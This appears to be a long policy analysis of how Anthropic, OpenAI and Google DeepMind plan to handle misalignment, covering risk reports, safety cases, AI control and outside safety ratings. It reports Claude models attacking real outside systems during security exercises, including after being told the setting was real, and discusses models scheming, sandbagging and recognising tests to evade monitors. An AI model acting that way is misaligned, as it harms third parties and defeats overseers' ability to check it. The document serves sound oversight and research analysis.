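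In 2024, the Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman published *The Checklist*, his personal view of what the company, or another like it, would have to accomplish. He divided the work into a period of preparation, one in which AI systems do much of the safety research, and one after AI has become broadly superhuman. People would need to make the first very capable systems safe enough to do useful research on their successors, but they would not need to solve the alignment of superintelligence in advance. *The Checklist* covers later stages than Google DeepMind's paper does, but it did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything if an item remained unfinished.

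Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is an official document that sets dates, which neither *The Checklist* nor Google DeepMind's paper does. Dates work best for projects the company already has some idea how to complete, such as its automated search for jailbreaks. A date for proving that a model has no dangerous aims would be little more than a guess.

In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. This suggests that automation can help with known failures, because developers can measure whether they have become less common. The study is much less informative about failures nobody has noticed and fixes that only teach a model to hide the behaviour from the measurement. Alignment researchers, human or automated, also have to find the right problem and judge whether the evidence for a solution is sound.

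Automated research must also keep up with the models it is meant to make safe. Suppose an alignment project takes a year, with six months of work that AI can do twice as fast and six months of checking that only people can do. With AI, the project takes nine months. If AI has also doubled the pace of capability research, those nine months bring 18 months of progress at the old rate, so the safety team falls further behind even though it works faster. To prevent this, developers would have to automate the checking too, or slow down capability research until the checking was finished.

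Automating the checking requires trust in the system that does it. Anthropic has warned that a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence for its own safety, and Shah and colleagues warn that AI monitors may be misaligned and fail to report misconduct. A weaker model that developers have good reason to trust could check a stronger one, but only if the gap in capability isn't too large. Using AI for alignment research is therefore a reasonable plan for the next few generations of models, but there is much less support for the idea that developers could repeat it all the way to superintelligence.

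### Whether the framework waits for the research

Google DeepMind's two documents are closely linked on misuse but only loosely on misalignment. In outlining their strategy, Shah and colleagues say the company puts its approach to misuse into practice through the Frontier Safety Framework, but they name no equivalent for misalignment. Google DeepMind cites the paper in two of the framework's footnotes, one of which refers readers to the chapter on misalignment for examples of safeguards. These safeguards "may include" monitoring, auditing and alignment training.

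The company can't have overlooked the connection, since Flynn and Dragan helped write the paper and announced version 3.0 of the framework five months later. They and their colleagues still left the company free to choose its methods and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new governance section as thin.

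A more serious gap is that development can continue before misalignment is addressed. If a model reaches the stealth level or one of the critical levels for AI research, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk of harm from misalignment before releasing it or using it for high-risk internal work. The company says explicitly that this is "not required" for further development, which is subject only to security requirements that it can meet by matching other developers. Google DeepMind could therefore conclude that a model was too likely to deceive its overseers to be released, then train a more capable one without solving the problem.

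A failed alignment method could still cause some delay. Google DeepMind counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal use. A model that reached one of these levels would need adequate safeguards before it could do much of the research on its successor, probably including alignment research. As developers come to rely on AI for this work, limiting internal use would come close to limiting development. But people could continue the work themselves or with an older model. For a model at the stealth level, Google DeepMind can also lift the restriction by judging it very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, but the company doesn't say how it would establish that.

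OpenAI has come closer to making alignment results a condition for the next step. It tests models for alignment before using them internally and has an unfinished rule on documentation for reinforcement-learning runs. Anthropic's strongest promise to delay applies only while it has a clear lead. Neither company requires debate, robust training or interpretability to succeed before it proceeds, and none of the three companies has an unconditional rule that it must be able to verify alignment before training a more capable model.

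Google DeepMind has a serious account of how it might align systems somewhat more capable than people, so critics who say that developers have no ideas about alignment are wrong. But the company can fail to do what that account describes and still comply with its framework, so the claim that critics have looked in the wrong document is only partly right.

### Why developers won't put research on a schedule

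Developers have a good reason not to treat alignment methods like other safeguards. A company that promises to encrypt its model weights knows roughly what to build, how long it will take and how to check the result, but nobody knows whether debate will work for systems far more capable than people. A framework that required debate by 2027 could tie a company to a bad method or tempt it to claim success just to meet the deadline. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect to change it as evidence arrives. They also note that work on future problems may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary. OpenAI's four-year target for solving superintelligence alignment was dropped when the team responsible for it was disbanded, which shows the risk of setting deadlines for discoveries.

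This argument counts against requiring a particular method by a particular date, but not against making the next model wait for a result. A developer could commit not to train a much more capable system until outsiders agree that the developer can detect deception in its current one. That commitment would make further development depend on a discovery without setting a date for it, and the developer could accept evidence from any method that succeeds.

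The developers would probably make two further objections. The first is that they need capable models to study, as Amodei argued about the systems of 2023. This justifies building models advanced enough to show the problem, but it is a weaker reason to build the next one while the current model still shows the same problem and researchers have not finished studying it. The second is that restraint by some developers may accomplish little if an incautious one races ahead. Shah and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting common standards. It is a reason to seek a shared rule, but a company that won't wait alone could still publish the result it thinks everyone should wait for.

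Choosing that result would still be hard. Hubinger argued that a poor test of deception could be worse than none, because a model that recognised the test might pass it and reassure everyone. But developers already have to decide whether their alignment evidence is good enough each time they release a model or restart training, so leaving the standard unwritten doesn't avoid the difficulty.

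## Written safety arguments: Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and OpenAI's safety cases

A developer that has to judge its own alignment evidence can at least write down its reasoning so that others can check it for mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic published such an argument about models it was already using, and OpenAI proposed that developers write one before they continue training.

### Arguing that a system is safe

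Such documents follow the form of the safety case, which engineers in safety-critical industries have long used. A safety case typically has a main claim, smaller claims that would together establish it, and evidence for each smaller claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the claim of safety to deployment in a given context. Context matters because a good argument for letting a model answer customers' questions may not justify letting it run the company's computers.

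Under a capability-threshold framework, the developer may go ahead if testers look for danger and don't find it. A safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe before going ahead, so missing evidence counts against the developer. Larkspur, the invented company whose model twice switched off the logging on a test machine, would have to explain why the model won't do this in real use, or why it wouldn't matter if it did. Reporting that the behaviour hadn't come back would not be enough.

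This is much harder to show than it may sound. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, the result supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1% of such cases. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without misbehavior. Even those would be weak evidence if the model could distinguish trials from real use.

A rule requiring safety cases would set a standard for the highest tier and a condition for resuming paused work, both of which the frameworks mostly lack. Work could resume once the developer could make the argument. But the rule would still be a form of risk-gating, because it would specify what a developer must prove about a system, not how to build one for which that is true. The written argument does show researchers which evidence is missing, so it is more useful to them than just an instruction to halt.

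### The eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as of 15 July. The misalignment section is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic worries that a model with extensive access inside an organisation could use it to help cause a catastrophe.

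Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations. "Covert capabilities" are, roughly, abilities that let a model do harm without being noticed. Anthropic's argument has eight main claims.

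| Claim | Strength Anthropic gives it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Observed behaviour |
| 3. The models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Observed behaviour and evidence about training |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | Mostly observed behaviour |
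| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Mitigation |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Mitigation |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the threats that matter | Sufficiently | Completeness of the analysis |
| 8. Risk that somebody deliberately engineered misalignment into a model | Low | Mostly mitigation, by preventing tampering |

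The worst case is a model that is misaligned throughout without anyone at Anthropic knowing. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, so its argument depends heavily on the third claim, that no such misalignment exists.

Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with its earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with adversarially designed training, "somewhat unlikely" based on an examination of how it trained these particular models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment. It combines these judgments into "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the reasons can fail separately.

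The alignment assessment and Anthropic's good experience with earlier models probably aren't independent evidence. If the assessment misses some kind of misalignment, earlier versions of it probably missed the same kind in earlier models. Anthropic's good experience with those models would then partly reflect its failure to notice problems.

Anthropic had already become less confident in the argument from experience. In a risk update on Mythos Preview earlier in the year, it gave "less overall weight to this continuity argument" because the model was so much more capable than Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The argument becomes weaker with each large jump in capability.

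Anthropic's confidence also varies across the parts of the fifth claim. It considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophes that begin with its own use of the models, whether or not the damage is reversible. It says the same of "diffuse sandbagging", roughly, deliberate underperformance across many tasks. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work when outsiders use the models, and relies more on catastrophe being less likely there in the first place.

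### What the cybersecurity incidents showed

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In these incidents, Claude models attacked real outside systems during misconfigured security exercises.

In a separate assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. This behavior somewhat supports the claim that known misalignment does little expected harm, but it gives less support to the claim about covert capabilities, because a model that doesn't hide its actions may still be able to hide them.

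In one less reassuring follow-up test, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone in the real world but still attacked.

People can also disagree about what such behaviour shows. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, according to the exchange thezvi published, and Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. If the same logs can support either reading, an argument from observed behaviour depends a good deal on who interprets them.

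### How the inability argument has shrunk

Anthropic's first document of this kind was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for possible future obligations under the company's policy and concluded that the sabotage risk was very low but not fully negligible.

The pilot relied much more on what the models couldn't do. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It also couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers asked it to.

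By August 2026, only the point about secrecy had a counterpart among the eight main claims. Anthropic could hardly have argued that its models were too unreliable to do damage when Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) took that estimate from the same report.

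Inability arguments are often the best arguments available, and developers can honestly use them while they are true. However, ordinary progress makes them false. Safety researchers can delay this a little, for example by keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, but a developer that sets out to build ever more capable systems should expect its inability argument to stop being true at some point.

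### The argument without its first claim

If Anthropic applied the same argument to a system far more capable than people and had to drop the claim that it lacks strong covert capabilities, seven claims would remain, but several of them would implicitly depend on the dropped claim.

The alignment assessment weakens most, because a model that can recognise a test can adjust its behaviour to it. The assessment is good evidence only about a model that can't hide its aims. The claims about mitigation also weaken, since safeguards against a model's own misconduct usually depend on a person or a system noticing it. Claim 7 becomes doubtful because a system that plans better than its overseers may find a way to cause harm that none of them thought of.

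To illustrate with invented figures, suppose everything Anthropic knows about its training leaves a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. An aligned model passes the alignment assessment 95% of the time, while a misaligned one that is bad at hiding passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to about 2.6%. If safeguards would stop the harm in 60% of the remaining cases, there is about a 1% chance of harm that they wouldn't stop.

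If the misaligned model is good at hiding and also passes 95% of the time, Anthropic learns nothing from a pass, and the chance that the model is misaligned stays at 20%. If the safeguards would stop such a model in only 20% of cases, the remaining risk is 16%. That is roughly 16 times as large as before, though the training hasn't changed, because better hiding undermined both the assessment and the safeguards.

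The evidence about training holds up best, because it concerns what training tends to produce, not how the finished model behaves when people are watching. But from this evidence Anthropic concludes only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The experiments would also need to be repeated on much more capable models, since the results might not carry over. Anthropic's protection against people tampering with a model may also hold up, but it addresses a different danger.

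Anthropic acknowledges four limitations. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Their capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. All four problems would probably be worse for a superhuman system.

Anthropic wrote the report about the models of July 2026, and an argument can be sound for those models without extending to their successors. It would be unfair to call the report a failure for not covering the successors. But it can't serve as the missing account of how to make superintelligence safe, because the parts that would still apply to superintelligence are among its weakest.

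### METR's review

Anthropic had METR review the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz wrote in a heading that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

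These two findings are consistent, because experts who doubt Anthropic's method may have other reasons to think that the models of July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A doubtful method matters little when its conclusion is easy to believe for other reasons, but it will matter much more for models whose safety is in question. Anthropic seems to agree, since Transformer reported that the company wrote in its update on Mythos Preview that its evaluation processes fell short of the rigour more capable models would require.

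A reviewer who has only the text can judge whether the claims support the conclusion, but would need more access to check whether the experiments and logs show what Anthropic reports. METR had such access when it studied the section on automated research, and it concluded that the public report had understated the company's acceleration. That finding is a reason to review the misalignment argument in the same depth.

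Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions. It expects different terms in future. Even an unused veto may make readers wonder about reviews they never see, so dropping it would make a favourable verdict more valuable to Anthropic.

The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is an easy way to find errors and omissions. But Claude's approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, because a model with the covert capabilities in question might approve it for reasons other than its accuracy.

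### OpenAI's cases for training runs

Anthropic's report mainly describes models already in use. OpenAI's September guidelines would require a developer to document its safety reasoning earlier, before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. They cover only this training, not the model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

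The earlier timing changes what a developer can argue, because nobody can assess the alignment of a model that doesn't exist yet. Before a run, a developer can cite how earlier models and partly trained versions behaved, and how it plans to contain and monitor the new one. OpenAI grouped its guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring, which correspond respectively to the claims that the model won't attempt harm, that it couldn't get out if it did, and that somebody would notice in time.

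OpenAI said in November that it relies heavily on containment while training a model. Once employees and then customers can use the model, it relies less on containment and more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to.

This arrangement makes sense because it doesn't require proof of alignment before anyone could have it. But the claims a developer can make early on are the ones that become hardest to defend as models become more capable. The plan works only if evidence of alignment becomes strong enough to rely on before containment becomes too weak, and OpenAI has not shown that this will happen.

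In one of its September suggestions, OpenAI proposed that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set specific thresholds that would block progress. This is more definite than any of Anthropic's eight claims because it identifies in advance a finding that would defeat the safety argument. The rule works only if the threshold is well chosen and developers can measure recognition in a model that may have learned not to mention it.

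OpenAI acknowledged that its safety cases do not yet meet the standard of those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributed this to the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of AI capability. A new model may acquire abilities that nobody designed, whereas an aircraft designer knows roughly what a new wing is supposed to do.

OpenAI described safety cases as something to build towards, then seven weeks later listed them among the new processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true if the company is now writing rough safety cases. Outsiders would need to see one, or a candid independent review of one, to know whether it is an argument that could fail or just a form that staff fill in.

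The next step would be for developers to agree on what such an argument must contain. In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on them to settle which improvements in monitoring they need before crossing each capability threshold, according to the news outlet Anews. Such an agreement would set one important claim in advance and give any single company less control over it. It would also need measurements that others can check. InfoCom reported that the perplexity scores OpenAI published as a contribution to a common measure come from its internal code and that third parties can't verify them.

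### Greenblatt's estimate

Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that nobody should count on "high-assurance" safety cases becoming good enough in time. These are structured, auditable arguments that an AI system is very unlikely to lead to an existential catastrophe, given how the developer will use it. He suggested a total risk below 0.25% over the company's whole life as a possible standard, though he called that number a guess and had some sympathy for 1%.

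If a company builds and uses AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, he estimated a less than 20% chance that the company would produce such a case for it. He gave no such estimate for a world where AI develops more slowly, or for one where governments make everyone stop.

Part of his reasoning was that the case would very likely need Level 5 security for the model's weights, which he doubted any company could achieve in four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity. Anthropic has since cited the difficulty of Level 5 as an example of why it would not promise the safeguards on its own.

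The rest is mostly about scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims from its developers. Greenblatt thought that even if the model's design, the experiments and its behaviour all looked favourable, he might still put the chance that it was scheming at 3%. The developer would then need to cut the risk roughly twelvefold to reach 0.25%. He thought there was only about a 15% chance of getting evidence that favourable.

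He considered AI control the most promising way to do this. But he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive, and about a 25% chance that it couldn't achieve a fourfold reduction.

He also considered the hope that AI will do the research. Suppose a company has one year with systems that triple the rate of research labour and another with systems that multiply it by ten, and loses half the benefit to delays and other frictions. It gains about six extra years of safety work, but five of the six come from the more powerful systems, and the company would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

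These percentages are one person's judgement, and the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability of scheming. A reader who is four times as optimistic would start at 0.75% instead of 3%, which is still three times Greenblatt's limit. The limit matters as much, because a developer starting from 3% would need only a threefold reduction to meet a limit of 1%, and by his own figures that is probably achievable. The security problem would remain, since he thought Level 5 was likely necessary even for a case that allowed a 5% risk.

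Greenblatt also concluded that no company was likely to pause on its own because it couldn't make a safety case. The pause would have to last many years, and he thought a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't take one, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from the others. Events so far fit this prediction. A year later and for a similar reason, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, and the temporary pauses of 2026 whose length is known lasted days or weeks.

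### The use of an argument that falls short

Defenders of written arguments can accept all of this and still want them, because other people can find the weaknesses in even a weak argument once it is written down. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) offers decent evidence for this. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly but that more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic then gave METR a revised version, dated 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

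Writing the August report also exposed a fault in the classifiers that Anthropic was supposed to have in place to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, about 133 million in total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who had accepted a claim that the classifiers blocked such help would have been wrong about a large share of the use inside the company.

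Thezvi was sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it didn't have to. He added that this assumes the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

Greenblatt disagrees with less of this defence than his estimate suggests. He thought work on safety cases with looser limits would mostly have the same effect as ordinary risk analysis, and that risk analysis is often the better way to think when development will probably continue whatever the result. He worried that people would spend years on tests that could reassure everyone if they went well but would change nobody's plans if they went badly. He preferred tests that can produce clear evidence of danger, which might persuade people outside the company.

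By that measure, Anthropic's report is a fairly good risk analysis but not much of a gate. Axios reported that the company had found that the risk had risen but was not slowing development broadly. That may have been the right decision for a risk rated "low". For the next report to serve as a gate, Anthropic would have to state beforehand which rating or failed claim would make it stop. Greenblatt similarly asked readers who disagreed with him to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, so that they wouldn't gradually get used to the danger.

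## The AI Safety Index and other outside ratings

Developers mostly judge their own safety arguments, but outsiders can compare what developers publish. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies. Its reviewers grade a company's framework separately from its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, so the index is a fairly direct test of the claim that a framework falls short of a full safety plan.

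### How the panel reaches its grades

The institute picks companies that have released some of the most capable models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as policies, research papers and news reports. The institute also sends each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered this time.

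The staff stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition on 3 June, so the panel could not consider OpenAI's first Critical model, the year's training pauses or Anthropic's August risk report.

Seven volunteer experts graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer covered the domains that matched their expertise, gave every company one grade per domain, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0), averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

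### What earns credit for existential safety

The existential safety domain has four indicators.

| Indicator | What earns credit | What the institute found |
|---|---|---|
| Existential safety strategy | A published, detailed plan for keeping AI at or beyond human level aligned and under control | No such public plan at any of the nine |
| Internal monitoring and control | Concrete measures, tied to capability thresholds, for catching misaligned models in use inside the company | Commitments or working systems at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; no public plan at the others |
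| Technical safety research | Publications that could help avert large-scale harm | Since 2023, 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba and none from the others |
| Support for outside research | Mentoring, funding and deep access to models | Mentoring and funding at the three leading companies; at most access to models elsewhere |

Under the strategy indicator, a company would ideally have a research agenda "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon, criteria for halting, a way to stop insiders from seizing political power with a superintelligent system, and an account of how to share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment. This is close to the strong version of the critics' demand, which is for a worked-out solution in advance. It also covers much more than alignment, so a company that had solved alignment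 could still lose marks for having no answer on unemployment.

An A requires quantitative safeguards, and the institute found no company that had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of its systems. A company can earn a C with a basic strategy, general preparedness and a research focus. A D means its plans for alignment and control are vague or incomplete, and an F means it has no credible strategy.

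### Two columns of grades

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* in November 2024, covering six companies, and the second in July 2025. The third edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) came out that December and covered eight companies. The Independent reported that none of them scored above a D for existential safety and that five got an F. Anthropic and OpenAI did slightly better than a D in the July 2026 edition, though some readers have mistakenly applied the earlier result to it.

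| Company | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Existential safety, December 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | D at most | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | D at most | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | D at most | C | C |
| Meta | C- | F | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | F | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D | D- |
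| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The institute adds to the confusion by writing in its summary that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety. This is true, but the highest grade in its tables is a D+. Small grade changes between editions don't mean much either. OpenAI's overall grade fell to a C because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

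Every company that got more than an F for its framework got a lower grade for existential safety. Anthropic's two grades differ by 1.4 points on the four-point scale, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's each differ by a full letter. If a good framework amounted to a full safety plan, or usually came with one, the companies with the best frameworks should have done well on both. By the panel's standards, Anthropic has a nearly robust framework but a weak strategy for existential safety.

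The gap may simply exist because the standards are harder to meet in one domain than in the other, or because the two domains had different reviewers. But in explaining their grades, the reviewers said they found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading companies, and ranked them above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. Since half of the indicators reward research, a company can earn marks for existential safety without having a plan. The D+ grades may therefore overstate how much of a plan Anthropic and OpenAI have, which supports the critics.

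Google DeepMind's grade is harder to defend. The institute gave reviewers a summary of the company's long technical paper on AGI safety, but introduced it with a statement in bold that the company had no explicit strategy for ensuring alignment or control. That is literally correct, because Shah and colleagues call the paper's plan a roadmap and not a solution. But a C requires only a basic strategy with a research focus, and the paper seems to meet that standard.

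The reviewers may have marked the company down for its conduct. The evidence they received showed that Google DeepMind had weakened its language on pausing. In the first version of its framework, it wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development if its safeguards weren't ready. In the second, it wrote that its response plan "may involve" doing so, and in the third it made no such commitment. Meta made a similar change in April 2026, when it replaced the instruction "Stop" at its Critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". The institute listed these changes as evidence on existential safety, but they are also changes to frameworks, so the two columns overlap somewhat.

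Some reviewers also objected to the research itself. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another thought the same of alignment, arguing that some of the worst harms so far came from chatbots that were too eager to please their users. These reviewers might give a low mark even to a company with a detailed plan based on alignment and interpretability, so a D sometimes means that they doubt the plan would work, not that they found no plan.

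### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates the frameworks in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary provision) on each criterion. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute specific judgements. The institute, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

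| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These percentages don't measure how safe a company is, and the researchers call their standard aspirational for such a young industry. A defender of the frameworks could fairly add that aviation had decades of accidents to learn from.

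The last column of the table is evidence against part of that defence. It shows the score a framework would get if it combined the best provision from any of the twelve companies for each criterion. Anthropic was 66 points short of a perfect score. It could have gained 20 of those points by copying its peers, but no company's provisions were complete enough to earn the other 46.

The gap between what companies had written and what they could have copied was largest in governance. Most companies had no equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and seven of the twelve scored nothing for internal audit. Fixing these omissions requires no scientific breakthrough, so the incrementalist defence does not excuse them.

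That defence applies much better to loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found the safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". They wanted specific measures, but companies typically described open research directions. This finding is close to the critics' central complaint, and it is based on the text of the frameworks rather than on anyone's opinion of the companies' research.

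The study also supports two complaints that Simeon Campos made in 2023 about Anthropic's first policy. Two years later, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate, and none scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks. But Campos co-wrote the study, and its criteria come from a proposal he led, so it documents his complaints carefully but doesn't independently confirm them.

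SaferAI had another interest in the results because it had helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this, and a framework written with their advice might well meet more of their criteria, but SaferAI's involvement still makes G42's ranking less informative.

### How independently the ratings agree

The institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, and both criticise vague thresholds and weak independent oversight. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute did its own grading, but it used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

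SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to stop, while the institute's panel assessed version 3.2, which did not. The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel gave Anthropic credit for its detailed thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Officer and the outside review of its risk reports. A company can evidently weaken the most important commitment in its framework and stay at the top if the rest of the document is better than its rivals'.

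The agreement about systems beyond human control is more informative. The institute didn't use SaferAI's indicators for existential safety, and its panel considered research and internal practices that Stelling and colleagues had deliberately left out. Both groups nevertheless concluded that companies had not shown how they would prevent loss of control, though they read many of the same public documents.

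The outside raters rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently. SaferAI put Meta ahead by 21% to 20% because Meta described more explicitly how its models might cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. The institute's panel gave Google DeepMind the better grade for its framework. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety practices more broadly, had Google DeepMind ahead by 20% to 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. The ranking therefore depends on whether a rating measures what a company promises or everything it does for safety.

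Other proposals would give different results. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) set out seven criteria, graded from A to F, but did not apply them to any company. Some of its criteria are broad qualities, such as robustness, which SaferAI breaks down into specific practices. These are easier to check, but a framework can contain all of them and still have its thresholds in the wrong places.

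### Reasons for caution about the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the unchecked development of powerful AI, so it isn't a neutral party. In November 2026 it condemned Anthropic for racing towards self-improving systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the institute's reviewers share its concern about advanced AI. One of them, the researcher David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the institute published with the grades.

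The institute's views also affect what it measures. One of its information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose marks for rejecting a political position, however good its engineering is.

This bias may widen the gap between the two columns rather than lower all the grades equally, because reviewers who are very worried about superintelligence may be especially strict about existential safety. Less worried reviewers might have given Google DeepMind a C, but even they would have had trouble finding a published plan for controlling superintelligence at any of the nine companies. A company could disprove the finding that it has no such plan by presenting one.

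Averaging also hides how much the reviewers agree. Suppose three reviewers each give a company a D+ for existential safety, which averages to 1.3, a D+. If they instead gave it a C+, a C- and an F, the average would be 1.33, and the company would still get a D+. All three reviewers think the company's plans are weak in the first case, while in the second, two think it has at least the beginnings of a strategy and the third thinks it has none. Readers can't tell which happened, because the institute publishes only selected comments.

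The most serious limitation is that a company may do more than it discloses. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and must assume that companies' official reports are true. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had an existential risk strategy but had not published it. It also said it logs all internal use of its models and checks the logs for abnormal behaviour. It got an F for existential safety, the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not answer the survey.

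Public information is enough to judge whether a company meets the weak version of the critics' demand, which is for a published plan, so a secret strategy fails however good it is. But judging how dangerous a company is requires inside information, because the situation inside may be better than the public record suggests or, as METR found with Anthropic's automated research, more worrying.

Ratings based only on a framework's final text can also be too generous, because they miss what a company removed from earlier drafts and whether it kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model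 card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

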